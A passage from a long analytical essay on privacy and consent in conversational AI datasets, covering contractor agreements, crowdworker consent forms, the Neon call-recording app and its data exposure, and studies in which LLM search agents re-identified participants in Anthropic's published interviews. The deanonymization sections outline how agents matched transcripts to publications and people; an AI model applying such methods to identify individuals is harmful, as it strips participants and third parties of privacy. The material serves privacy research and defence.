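Under US copyright law, freelancers own what they write unless they agree otherwise in writing. Companies therefore normally ask contractors to assign their rights, and contractors who do so cannot use copyright to stop the company from selling or publishing the text. RealPersonaChat's speakers also waived copyright, but they knew the researchers would publish the conversations, whereas a commercial contractor may know only that the client can use the text however it likes.

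Contracts usually also require confidentiality. This protects the company's secrets and, if the work involves reading other people's chats, those people's privacy. But confidentiality can also work against the contractor. A vendor may not tell her who its client is, in which case she cannot ask that client to delete her text.

Owning the text does not give a company unlimited rights over the personal information in it. If Ruth wrote her message to the landlord as paid work in Europe, the GDPR would still apply. The company could rely on its contract with Ruth only for what the contract requires, such as paying her and checking her work. Training later models on what she revealed about herself would probably need another legal ground. The company could not rely on the contract to use data about Anna, because Anna is not a party to it.

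California's privacy law has covered contractors' data since 2023. A contractor who lives there can ask a large company to delete personal information it collected from her, and the company must pass the request on to businesses that bought the information, unless doing so is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The company may refuse if it needs the information to perform its contract with her, and it could argue that supplying her conversations to a client is part of that contract. Anna would be worse off than in Europe, because the Californian right covers only information that a company collected from the person making the request, and the information about Anna came from Ruth.

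OpenAI's *Global Employee and Contractor Privacy Policy* covers employees and individual contractors, and makes the company that engaged them primarily responsible for answering their requests under data protection law. A contractor who works directly for OpenAI can therefore send requests to OpenAI, but someone who works through a vendor would probably have to start with the vendor, which may have delivered the conversations months earlier.

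### OpenAI's form for crowdworkers

Short tasks on Prolific tend to come with something closer to a research consent form. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) studied whether ChatGPT's replies change with the user's name. For the study, 454 workers compared pairs of replies and judged, for example, whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. The workers did not write any conversations. They earned $1.15 for reading the instructions and 50 cents per judgement, or about $16.65 for the median of 31 judgements.

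In the form, which the paper reprints, the team told workers that the task was voluntary and part of a scientific research project, and that only the team would have the original data. The team would remove "any potentially identifying information" before sharing the data. It could then use the data for unrelated research, pass it to other researchers, or put it in a public repository for "interested parties" to analyse.

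The form gives clear notice of publication but doesn't mention withdrawal. It is also ambiguous about when consent begins: according to one sentence, workers give permission by completing the task, and according to another, they agree by clicking the button and taking part. A worker who stopped after ten judgements could not tell whether the team would keep them. The form doesn't name OpenAI or give a contact, though workers can message researchers through Prolific. It has no content warning, although the paper includes a warning that readers may find its examples offensive.

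The promise to remove identifying information is realistic for ratings, because the only personal details the form lists are gender, race and country. If a company used the same form for open-ended conversations, it would have to find and remove details like "the only vet in Thornmouth" to keep that promise.

The study also drew on real ChatGPT conversations, which the workers never saw. Software removed personal information from these conversations before a language model analysed them and produced statistics. Eloundou and colleagues list as one advantage of this method that people see less of users' private chats. The workers instead saw prompts from WildChat and LMSYS, another public collection of chatbot conversations. This protected ChatGPT's users better but meant that strangers read more of what WildChat's users had written, though WildChat's users had at least agreed to publication.

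### Community Alignment

Meta paid contractors to write conversations as well as rate replies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied whether models could learn from people with different values. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between ready-made replies, so they had little opportunity to disclose anything. Their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 models. The researchers then collected and published Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

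A data-labelling platform hired the annotators at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. This is far more than PRISM's £9. Either Meta or the annotator wrote the first message of each conversation. The annotator chose the best of four replies and continued for two to four turns, writing every later message. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in their own words.

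Supplying the opening message gives a project some control over what people disclose, but not for long. One of the paper's illustrative prompts is "I'm struggling with a loss". An annotator continuing from this opening might invent a bereavement or describe a real one, and a reader could not tell which. Annotators' explanations can also reveal personal details. In one that Zhang and colleagues quote, the annotator praises a reply for recognising that each child develops at their own pace, which could suggest that the annotator is a parent.

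The median annotator held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and made 67 comparisons. An annotator with both medians would have written about 40 messages even if Meta had supplied every opening. Zhang and colleagues kept each annotator's work together in the dataset so that researchers could study personalisation. They also recorded age, gender and ethnicity, and used these to build balanced subsets. As with PRISM, these choices make re-identification easier.

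The paper's main text covers pay, training, attention tests and audits of the written explanations, with further details of the collection in an appendix. The main text does not describe what annotators agreed to about publication, whether the team checked for personal information, what content the team prohibited, or how an annotator could withdraw. An external advisory group reviewed the project's plans, but the main text does not specify whether the group considered any of these matters.

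Meta already had people checking the quality of the explanations. It could have asked them to flag personal details and read a sample of the messages too, with little extra work. Publishing the consent wording, as the PRISM team did, would have taken even less work and would let other researchers judge what they may fairly do with the data.

### Contractors who read users' chats

Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's message, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several possible replies. This work is separate from the reviews OpenAI has announced for users who may be planning to hurt someone.

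The contractors do not see usernames, but above some messages they see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, including earlier uses of the chatbot and sometimes where the user lives. OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through its Privacy Filter model first, and acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. In its description of the model, OpenAI warns that it can miss "uncommon identifiers or ambiguous private references". Ruth's description of Anna could easily get through, and a summary that mentioned Ruth's earlier questions about multiple sclerosis would make Anna even easier to recognise.

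OpenAI's instructions tell contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information. This could keep a message out of training, but by then a stranger has read it. The contractor's work also creates new text about the user. A summary of Ruth's request would probably mention a sister who needs a ground-floor flat, and a company that deleted only the original conversation would still have that detail.

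Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote, which suggests that they did not expect a human to read it. A person who works with the messages told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. A privacy policy may permit this without users realising it. Far more users would see a short notice beside the text box than read a policy.

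Meta's contractors described more obvious disclosures. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four people who worked on Meta projects through Outlier and Alignerr, two platforms that recruit workers to train AI. The workers said they had seen users' real names, phone numbers, email addresses, selfies and explicit photos. They said that such details were more common, and less often removed, than in similar projects for other companies.

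A Meta spokesperson replied that the company limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle it. The spokesperson added that contractors on projects to personalise AI may see certain personal information, in line with Meta's published policies. Both accounts could be true, because the contractors may have worked on personalisation. Four interviews are too few to establish how often this happened, but they show that some contractors saw direct identifiers despite the limits on access.

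The practice is older than chatbots. Smith recalls 2019 reports that contractors for Apple, Amazon and Microsoft had listened to people's voice recordings. Facebook's contractors transcribed users' audio chats without knowing how the company had obtained them. Facebook said the users had opted in to transcription and that it had paused the work. Workers who don't know where a recording came from can't judge whether they should be listening to it, so a vendor should tell them what the speakers agreed to.

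### Neon's offer and its terms

In September 2025 a US app called Neon began paying people for recordings of their phone calls, which it planned to sell to AI companies. According to heise's *For AI training*, users earned 15 cents a minute, or 30 cents if the other person also used Neon, up to $30 a day. Neon also paid $30 for recruiting a new user. Eight days after its launch, it was the second most popular free app in Apple's US store.

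Neon obtained an irrevocable worldwide licence to sell, copy, publicly perform and adapt the recordings, and to let others do the same. The licence was exclusive, so users could not sell their own calls to anyone else. Users also gave up any claim over what Neon's customers made from the recordings. Disputes had to go to arbitration, with no class actions, unless a user posted a letter to an address in New York within 30 days.

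The company publicly promised never to sell personal data to third parties, and told users that its technology removed names, numbers and other personal details. Malwarebytes, in *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025), doubts that the company could remove these details reliably. Even if it could, the recording would still contain the user's voice, which friends may recognise and software can match with other recordings.

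Withdrawal was difficult. Users could ask Neon to delete their personal data, but it could refuse when the law allowed, and its licence was irrevocable, which suggests that it had no plan to recall recordings from buyers. Malwarebytes points out that to stop future recording, users had to close their account as well as delete the app, because otherwise Neon could still record them when another user called.

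A commenter quoted by Malwarebytes suggested that two friends could make money by talking about "pretend situations". This would protect the friends much as invented roles protected PersonaChat's workers, but a buyer who wanted natural conversation would be paying for acted conversation. Neon prohibited cruder tricks, such as long silences, playing recordings and one-sided monologues.

### The person at the other end

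Neon said that it recorded only its user's side of a call unless both people used the app. TechCrunch's *Neon, the No. 2 Social App on the Apple App Store* quotes the privacy lawyer Jennifer Daniels, who said that one-sided recording "is aimed at avoiding wiretap laws". US federal law lets one participant record a call, but some states, including California, require everyone's consent. Another lawyer suggested that Neon might record both sides and then delete the other person's words, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac. Most of the files that later became accessible were one-sided, except where both people used the app, as iDrop News' *This Popular Call Recording App Wasn’t Just Selling Your Data* reports. This offers some support for Neon's account, but Neon could still have recorded both sides and kept only one.

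If Ruth had phoned the landlord through Neon, one-sided recording would have kept his voice out of the file. It would not have protected Anna's privacy, because Ruth would have been the one describing Anna's illness. Ruth might also have repeated the landlord's answers to check that she had understood them, and the file would then have included what he said.

| Person | What Neon could capture | Agreement |
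|---|---|---|
| User who makes a call in the app | Their voice | Accepted the terms |
| User who receives a call from another user | Their voice | Accepted the terms, which covered all such calls |
| Non-user on the call | Their phone number, and anything the user repeats | None |
| Person the user talks about | Whatever the user says about them | None |
| Person near the phone whom a user secretly records | Their voice | None |

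People who had accepted Neon's terms did not necessarily know when it was recording them. iDrop News' *This App Records and Sells Your Calls* explains that when one user called another through the app, Neon recorded both people, even if the recipient had not set up their own phone to use it. Someone who had joined to sell calls to friends might therefore also sell a conversation with a relative by answering a call the relative made through the app.

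The people whom users secretly recorded were in the worst position. Reporters at TechCrunch, a technology news site, examined some of the recordings and transcripts and found signs that users were making long calls to record real conversations around them. Neon paid by the minute, which rewarded this, and it could not obtain consent from people it did not know were there.

Neon also made users liable if they infringed other people's rights during a call. heise gives the example of humming a copyrighted melody, but a clause this broad might also cover privacy. The clause would not stop Anna from bringing a claim against Neon, though Neon could then try to recover the cost from Ruth. A fairer arrangement would be a recorded announcement at the start of each call, like those many call centres use, so that the other person could object or hang up. An announcement would not help Anna, and Neon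 would probably lose many calls because plenty of people would refuse.

### The security flaw and Neon's return

Neon went offline within days of becoming popular. Engadget's *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered* reports that TechCrunch found that any logged-in user could access other people's recordings, transcripts and phone numbers. The reporters looked at the data Neon's servers sent about their own calls, then got the servers to send other users' data. The servers evidently did not check whether a record belonged to the person requesting it. According to heise's *Bugging app Neon revealed everything*, the audio files required no password, so anyone with a file's web address could play it.

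9to5Mac reports that the exposed records also gave the time and length of each call, how much it had earned, and the phone number of the person called. Neon's filter may have removed a name from a transcript, but the phone number beside the transcript would identify the speaker just as well. Neon needed to know whom to pay, but it could have kept payment records and phone numbers in a separate system from the recordings, so that an intruder who reached one system would not automatically have access to the other.

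Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down after the reporters contacted him. He told users that the app was going offline temporarily to add "additional layers of security", but did not mention that anyone had been able to access their calls. Users therefore could not warn the people they had spoken to, who had no Neon accounts and would not have received the message themselves. US state laws on data breaches mostly cover data such as Social Security and bank account numbers, so Neon may not have had a legal duty to notify anyone. But users needed the information to decide whether to close their accounts.

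Kiam apologised in a second email the following week. Engadget's *Viral app Neon vows to return* reports that users could not withdraw their earnings while the app was offline, and that Kiam promised to pay them in full, with a bonus, when it came back. This promise gave users who were having doubts a reason to keep their accounts.

The app returned in early November 2025. Aiello (2026) reports in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* that outside specialists, including the security team Unit 42, had helped review its code line by line. One of them, Ian Reid, became Neon's chief technology officer. Kiam admitted that before the original launch the company had not done penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. By March 2026 Neon had $25 million, and Kiam said the app had climbed back to third place in Apple's store.

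Kiam told Aiello that users returned partly because the company had been transparent with them, which is hard to reconcile with its first message about the shutdown. The code review was still worthwhile, and a company that stores private calls should have one before it opens to the public. But such a review deals with intruders and does not give the person at the other end of a call any say in whether Neon sells what a user repeats or reveals about them.

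Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes another app for selling personal data, which collects selected activity from people's phones, such as shopping habits and social media use. Its chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, expects AI laboratories to be the biggest buyers and believes that personal data could become "a completely new asset class". Axios notes that earlier attempts to pay consumers directly for their data have struggled to attract people. Shopping records are mostly about the person selling them, so Verb's sellers can consent to more of what they sell than Neon's can. This is less true of social media activity, much of which involves other people.

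## Anthropic's published interviews and the people identified from them

Neon assured its users that software removed names and numbers from their calls. Interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 help show how well such removal works, because outside researchers tried to identify the speakers. Anthropic ran the interviews mainly to test a new interviewing tool, and also to learn how people use AI at work, but as free-form conversations they raise the same problems as the datasets that developers train on.

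### What Anthropic released

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which its Claude model asked professionals about their use of AI. The interviewees were 1,000 people from a general range of occupations, 125 scientists, and 125 people in creative work such as writing or visual art. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworking platforms, but all had a main job other than crowdwork. Each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the model adapted its follow-up questions to the answers.

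Anthropic reports that everyone interviewed gave informed consent to the analysis and public release of their interview. It does not reprint the consent form or explain how it removed identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted some details, and quotes the script for the general workforce, in which Anthropic promised people that what they shared "won't be personally attributed to you".

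### Six interviews and the papers behind them

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, studied only the 125 interviews with scientists. She had a language model pick out the 24 that mentioned published work, such as a paper or dissertation. She then had a model with web search look for publications that fitted each description and rate its confidence in each match.

Seven interviews produced a match with the highest rating. Li compared each transcript with the publication and accepted six, in which details such as the methods, results, timeline and team make-up agreed. The seventh project was probably still under review, and the search had found earlier papers by many of the same people. That interview may become identifiable once the new paper appears.

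The six interviews that Li matched to publications are 25% of those she searched but only about 5% of all the interviews with scientists. A match to a publication doesn't always identify the interviewee. If a paper has several authors, any of them could be the interviewee unless the transcript reveals the speaker's role. Li writes that some of the six cases involved a thesis or dissertation, which has a single author. She doesn't say how many, so her study doesn't establish how many individuals she identified.

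Matching an interview to a group of five authors can still harm them, because colleagues may suspect all five of remarks that only one made. Some of the scientists doubted their own technical skills or implied criticism of their collaborators. Others described using AI in ways that might break an employer's or a journal's rules.

### Nine out of 33

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), whose team includes a researcher at Anthropic, applied a different method to the same interviews in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They selected 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and gave an AI agent, a model that can run its own series of searches, a profile drawn from each transcript. The agent gave names for 11 of them. The team judged nine of these names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic record. In the other 22 cases,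 the agent refused or gave no name.

Precision is the share of the attack's names that are right, here 9 out of 11, or 82%. Recall is the share of the people being sought that it named correctly, here 9 out of 33, or 27%. An attack with low precision mostly harms people who had nothing to do with the interviews.

The 82% is rough: one more name judged wrong would have lowered precision to 73%, and one more judged right would have raised it to 91%. Nobody had a list of the real participants to check against, so the nine are well-supported guesses. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but elsewhere they estimate that the agent identified "at least" nine, which is more than a manual check can establish.

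The researchers tested the method on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, whose identities they knew because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who had.

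Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other people. Even if it does, precision (the share of names given that are right) may not, because it depends on how many of the targets can be found. Suppose an attacker has transcripts from 1,000 people, only 100 of whom have a useful public profile. At the Hacker News rates, the agent would name about 67 of the 100 correctly and 7 wrongly. If it also wrongly named 7% of the other 900, it would make roughly 65 more errors, and fewer than half of its names would be right.

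An attacker can avoid this by acting only on the strongest matches. In another experiment, the team matched the earlier and later halves of Reddit users' posting histories. It calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, 90% of the matches the attack made could still be correct, though it would find only about 9% of the true matches.

### Why removing names was not enough

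A chemist might mention in an interview an unusual catalyst, a partnership with a brewery and a project that ended in 2023. Many chemists would match any one of these indirect identifiers, but perhaps only one published paper matches all three, and its first page lists the authors. Someone who found that paper could learn the chemist's name and university even if Anthropic had removed both from the interview.

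Lermen and colleagues point out that their agent uses the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the main change is the lower cost. Each attempt cost Li less than 50 cents and took about four minutes, while the agent in the larger study cost between $1 and $4 per person. Older automated attacks needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings. When Lermen and colleagues adapted one of them to link Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, it found 0.1% of the matches at 99% precision, while their own method found 45.1%. The newer attacks rely mainly on what people say, though writing style can also identify someone.

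The interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output, and its follow-up questions sometimes drew out details that made the project recognisable. Li says in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that people disclose information gradually in such conversations and may not fully realise how much they have shared.

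AI companies cannot easily block these attacks, because finding a paper from a description is also an ordinary research task. Some capable models are free to download, and their developers cannot monitor how people use them.

### Scientists and everyone else

Scientists are unusually easy to identify because their work is supposed to be new and they publish it under their own names in searchable indexes, while most people's work leaves no such record. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews to measure the difference this makes. Their first pass gave a confident answer for 124, but 60 of those answers named Anthropic's dataset and three named organisations. They then repeated the searches and kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 people, or 3.4%. The rate was highest among scientists, and only three of the 43 were creative professionals.

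| Study | Interviews searched | Matches accepted | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24, all with scientists | 6 publications | Compared each interview with the publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33, all with scientists | 9 people | Compared each interview with the person's academic profile |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 people | Required the same name in at least three of four runs |

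Repeating a search removes random errors, but a model can make the same mistake four times, so the true number could be below 43. It could also be higher, because none of these studies tested what a colleague might recognise from private knowledge.

Wen and Li then built 822 artificial interviews so that they would know the right answers. They based each one on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's institution, subject and publications together identify one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with a large cast. The test itself may also explain some of the gap, because the interviews included only 25% of the details they had collected about each actor, compared with 44% for journalists.

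The team chose people with a public presence, so these percentages don't show the risk for an average contributor. A WildChat user who asks for a soup recipe gives nothing to search for, but one who pastes in a cover letter listing three jobs may be as easy to find as a scientist. Anna might be too, if her practice in Thornmouth has a website. In most dialogue datasets, the average risk is probably low, but a few people are at high risk. A project can look for those people before publication by checking for unusual jobs, published work and local roles.

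### Anthropic's response

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release. She suggested that it withdraw the dataset, at least temporarily, then explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

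The company changed the dataset's description to make clear that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts. Li reports no further action by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson later told Northeastern University that Anthropic had not attributed any response to an individual, and that it follows rigorous de-identification procedures in research where people expect anonymity.

This is a good answer to a complaint about publication, because the interviewees knew that strangers would read their words, whereas Google had told the LaMDA writers the opposite. It is a weaker answer to a complaint about identification, because someone who hears that nothing will be "personally attributed" to them could reasonably conclude that readers won't learn who they are, even if Anthropic meant only that it would not name them itself. Scientists also found it hard to follow the advice to leave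 out identifying information when the interviewer had asked them to describe their research. Their consent could not cover the colleagues they criticised.

Anthropic took more care with its next set of interviews. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes conversations with 80,508 Claude users. The company told them in advance that it might publish their responses with identifying information removed. Staff manually checked the quotes they selected for publication. In a quote from a doctor in Israel, "[severe neurological disorder]" replaces the name of an illness. A short quote also gives someone trying to identify the speaker far less information than a full interview.

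The terms for interviews since 23 March 2026 allow Anthropic to publish de-identified responses and share interview data, including associated account data, with selected researchers and journalists, subject to any choices participants make during the session. A supplementary privacy policy also allows Anthropic to train models on the interviews. Neither document warns that someone might identify a participant from de-identified answers.

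### Testing before release

Lermen and colleagues suggest that, before publishing a dataset, researchers test whether AI agents can identify people in it. At Li's rate, one attempt on each of the 1,250 interviews would have cost Anthropic less than $625. A publisher may also be able to contact participants through the recruitment platform and ask whether the names are right, which outside researchers could not do.

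A test that identified no one would show only that one attack failed on one date. Li accepted six matches among the scientists and Lermen and colleagues accepted nine, so a single test can easily miss people. Models also improve quickly. Wen and Li compared several on 143 of their artificial interviews, all of which at least one model had already solved. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of the people when it could search the web, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. A publisher that repeats the test each year still cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

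The test also reduces the interviewees' privacy, because it sends interview details to a search engine and perhaps to another company's model. The consent form should mention this.

### Rewriting the text

Wen and Li used the same 143 interviews to compare ways of editing a transcript. The accuracy figures below are averages over 12 models and settings.

| Treatment | People correctly named | Characters changed |
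|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | None |
| Masking names, places and similar items | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 1.50% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |

They masked the interviews with Presidio, the tool the WildChat team used. The masking made little difference, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews.

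False details worked best, but they make the transcript inaccurate. A researcher studying how chemists use AI, for example, needs to know that the speaker is a chemist. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. A false detail could also lead someone searching for the speaker to the wrong person.

Removing identifying passages is more promising, because it protected people almost as well without inventing anything. However, the program that marked the passages was trained on searches by the same models Wen and Li tested it against, so it may do worse against new models. Editors could also make details less specific, for instance by changing "the only vet in Thornmouth" to "a vet". This is slow, but a project could reserve it for transcripts that fail a re-identification test.

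Telling the models not to identify anyone reduced average accuracy further, to 21.6%. This doesn't protect a publisher, because an attacker would leave the instruction out.

### Restricting access

A publisher can also keep the transcripts private and let researchers study them under supervision. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations between users and Claude without seeing any of them. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations, excluding groups with too few users.

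Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London, with $1,000 of Claude credits, spent two weeks trying to identify users from summaries of many people's conversations. They identified nobody, but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic had asked them to act as a "motivated intruder", the UK data-protection regulator's standard of a competent person who will use any public source. The test is encouraging, but full interviews are much harder to protect than these summaries, and someone pursuing a particular person might spend longer than two weeks.

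The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Because nobody could read the underlying conversations, researchers had trouble noticing when Claude had misclassified them. They relied on WildChat, an openly published dataset, to rehearse their questions and check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic chose groups it already knew, so a critic of the company might find it harder to join. It also decided which results to release, although its agreements let the researchers publish unflattering findings.

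For interviews, a better compromise would be a secure server where approved researchers can read whole transcripts but not download them. The transcripts would keep the detail that makes interviews worth studying, and the publisher could still remove the transcript of anyone who withdrew. A contractual ban on re-identification, like PRISM's, would be easier to enforce there than on a file that anyone can copy. Wen and Li are withholding their artificial interviews and designing a hosted service for researchers who want to run tests on them.

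### Telling participants about the risk

Whichever of these a project chooses, its consent form should say that someone may be able to identify participants from what they say about their work, even without their names, and that this may become easier with time. Scientists need a more specific warning that a description of a published project can lead to the paper and its authors.

A warning before the interview is not enough, because nobody knows yet what participants will reveal when they answer follow-up questions. The project could show participants the finished transcript and let them choose between open publication, access for approved researchers only, and no release, with the same pay for each. Anthropic's newer terms already refer to choices made during the session, so this would not be a large change.

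Even then, most people cannot judge what a search agent could do with their answers. If a project has tested the transcripts and the agent produced a participant's name, the project can tell them and show which passages led to it before they decide, which is more useful than a general warning.

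## Emotional and intimate conversations: AttuneBench and RealCompanion

Anthropic could have interviewed scientists about AI without asking them to describe a particular project, but a team testing whether a model notices grief, or remembers an illness someone mentioned weeks ago, can hardly avoid conversations about grief and illness. Two benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from 2026, AttuneBench and RealCompanion, contain such conversations. Their makers collected them for testing, but anyone can train on a public file, and the people in it face the same risks as contributors to a training dataset.

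### AttuneBench

For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had 11 adults in the United States hold 200 conversations with chatbots. Each conversation had a random topic from a list of 50 that included debt, breakups, body image and illness. Participants then marked what they had felt at every turn and which reply they would have preferred, and the team tested how well 11 models predicted their answers. The instructions asked participants to draw on their own lives and avoid role play, so the project could not protect them with invented roles.

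The team also collected health information before anyone started. Applicants reported any mental health diagnoses. Accepted applicants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, sleep, autistic traits and attention disorder, and could give details of recent traumatic events. Five of the 11 had at least one diagnosis.

Several of the safeguards were good. The team told participants that the chatbot was not a therapy tool, let them swap a distressing topic, and encouraged them to contact the project lead if they felt uncomfortable. It also encouraged them to leave out or change identifying details, then manually reviewed every conversation and removed any such details that remained, whereas PRISM's team read only the texts that software had flagged. The list of topics included "siblings" and "illness", so Ruth could easily have written about Anna here. A careful reviewer would have had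 a fair chance of noticing "the only vet in Thornmouth".

The consent statement, which Lubrano and colleagues reprint, is much weaker. In it, the data company Pareto told participants that it might collect their responses, usage data and "other relevant information". It promised to report "any results shared publicly" in a form that would not identify them. "Results" suggests scores, but the team released full transcripts, anonymised demographic details and summaries of the psychological tests. The statement does not mention publishing any of these. The data's CC BY licence also permits commercial reuse. The team asks people not to train models on the conversations, but the licence does not prohibit it.

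Participants could "withdraw from the study at any time", but it is unclear whether Pareto would then delete conversations they had already finished. They earned $20 an hour, plus $50 for every ten conversations the team accepted, so someone who had completed eight had a reason to keep going. The team reviewed its own plans against established research principles and reports no outside review, though an independent ethics board might well have noticed the difference between "results" and transcripts.

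With only 11 participants, anonymity is hard to promise. The release leaves out names, contact details, exact ages and any location more precise than a country. But the psychological summaries probably differ enough between participants for a reader to link each person's conversations, and one person had 50 conversations. The acknowledgements describe the participants as members of Pareto's annotation team, so colleagues may know who took part. The paper also discloses that one of the three people in a later pilot had been a participant, and gives that person's sex, age band and participant code. A colleague who knows who worked on the pilot could probably connect that person to 41 conversations.

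Lubrano and colleagues expect that some participants felt uncomfortable, but they did not ask people to rate this. Their mood questionnaires give some indication. Negative feelings rose by at least five points in 51 of the 200 conversations, on a scale that combines ten feelings, each rated from 1 to 7. Positive feelings rose by at least five points in 82. Someone who feels worse after talking about debt has not necessarily been harmed, but the team could have used these scores to check on anyone whose mood had fallen sharply.

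### Asking annotators about their own lives

Some researchers seek personal disclosures even from people they hire to label text. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) studied whether thinking about their own experience changes how people judge ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. They paid 104 workers on Prolific to rate the posts. Before rating, 60 of them read a short description of a local dispute and answered a chatbot's questions about their own lives. A model turned each worker's answers into a first-person narrative, which the worker could reread while rating.

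These workers rated the posts more harmful on average than the others did (3.12 versus 2.78 out of 5). They also disagreed more with each other, which the researchers welcomed because they wanted to capture different readings of the same post.

The chatbot had instructions to explore seven areas, including race, class, sexuality and disability, without ever naming them. The workers knew the study was about lived experience but could not tell where the questions were leading. Several disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status.

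The workers had more formal protection than AttuneBench's participants. An ethics board approved the study, and workers gave informed consent, could withdraw at any point and earned 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. The chatbot stopped after five turns. The team removed Prolific IDs and reviewed the narratives for identifying details before releasing them. Workers saw their own narrative before rating, which was worthwhile because five of the 12 narratives that the researchers checked against the conversations contained something the conversation did not support.

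The instructions printed in the paper required the chatbot to respond to any answer of 12 words or fewer by staying on the subject and asking for a specific moment or memory. This conflicts with Munir and colleagues' statement that the chatbot put no pressure on people who gave thin answers about sensitive subjects. In two of 12 sampled conversations, it kept asking in this way until the end. A short answer is one of the few polite ways to decline a question, so the chatbot should have moved on. A skip button would have been better still.

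Workers also disclosed things to each other through the explanations they wrote for their ratings. Each explanation had to be at least 50 words, and the form invited workers to mention their identity or experience. Each worker then saw up to three other people's explanations, without names. The team describes reviewing these texts before publication, but does not mention reviewing them before showing them to other workers.

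### RealCompanion

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains ten people's conversations with an AI companion, an application that acts as a persistent friend. The people were not working for anyone when they had these conversations. The conversations lasted between 36 and 120 days, and two people account for 73% of the messages. The benchmark tests whether a model can identify when something from the past matters, retrieve it, and interpret the person without making things up.

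| File for each person | Contents | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Every message in order, in rewritten words | 27,218 messages |
| Profile | Facts, people they mention, sources of stress, ways of coping, speaking style | 3,580 claims |
| Persona | Personality ratings, portraits of parts of their life, a clinical-style note | 390 fields, many of them empty |
| Chat test | Messages from the conversation with model answers | 2,034 items |
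| Question test | Written questions about the person | 3,312 items |

All ten people agreed to let their conversations be used for research and released. The conversations cover health and other special categories of data, so the team relies on explicit consent under the GDPR. Explicit consent requires a person to expressly agree to a specific use, so accepting an app's general terms is not enough. The ethics statement and datasheet do not give the wording of the consent, explain how to withdraw it, or state whether people agreed before or after confiding in the companion.

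The operator's own ethics committee approved the release. Behnam and colleagues acknowledge that this committee is not independent and that no institutional review board took part. Independent review would have been especially useful because the operator controls a companion that some users may be attached to, and those users may have worried that refusing would affect it. An outside board could have asked how the operator addressed this concern.

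It is also unclear whether the ten people knew what a model would write about them. The clinical-style note gives hypotheses about the person and the grounds for each. None of the ten reviewed the note or the personality ratings. Behnam and colleagues forbid using either as an assessment, and say they published both so that others could check how they were produced. A relative who recognised someone would probably still read the note as an assessment.

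The profiles also include 455 claims that an audit found unsupported, which the team kept so that others could check the audit. Keeping them is good scientific practice, but it makes doubtful statements about real people public. The team could have shown people their own profiles before publishing them. Five of the ten profiles have fewer than 60 claims and would take a few minutes to read.

The people users talked about had no say. In one example from the paper, a user writes that "julian is my exact standard", and the profile records a crush on Julian and a fondness for his hugs and smile. Julian is a substitute name, but the team used the same substitute throughout, so a reader can collect everything the user said about him. If Ruth had confided in this companion, Anna would probably have an entry too, and it would include her illness.

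### Why style survives the removal of names

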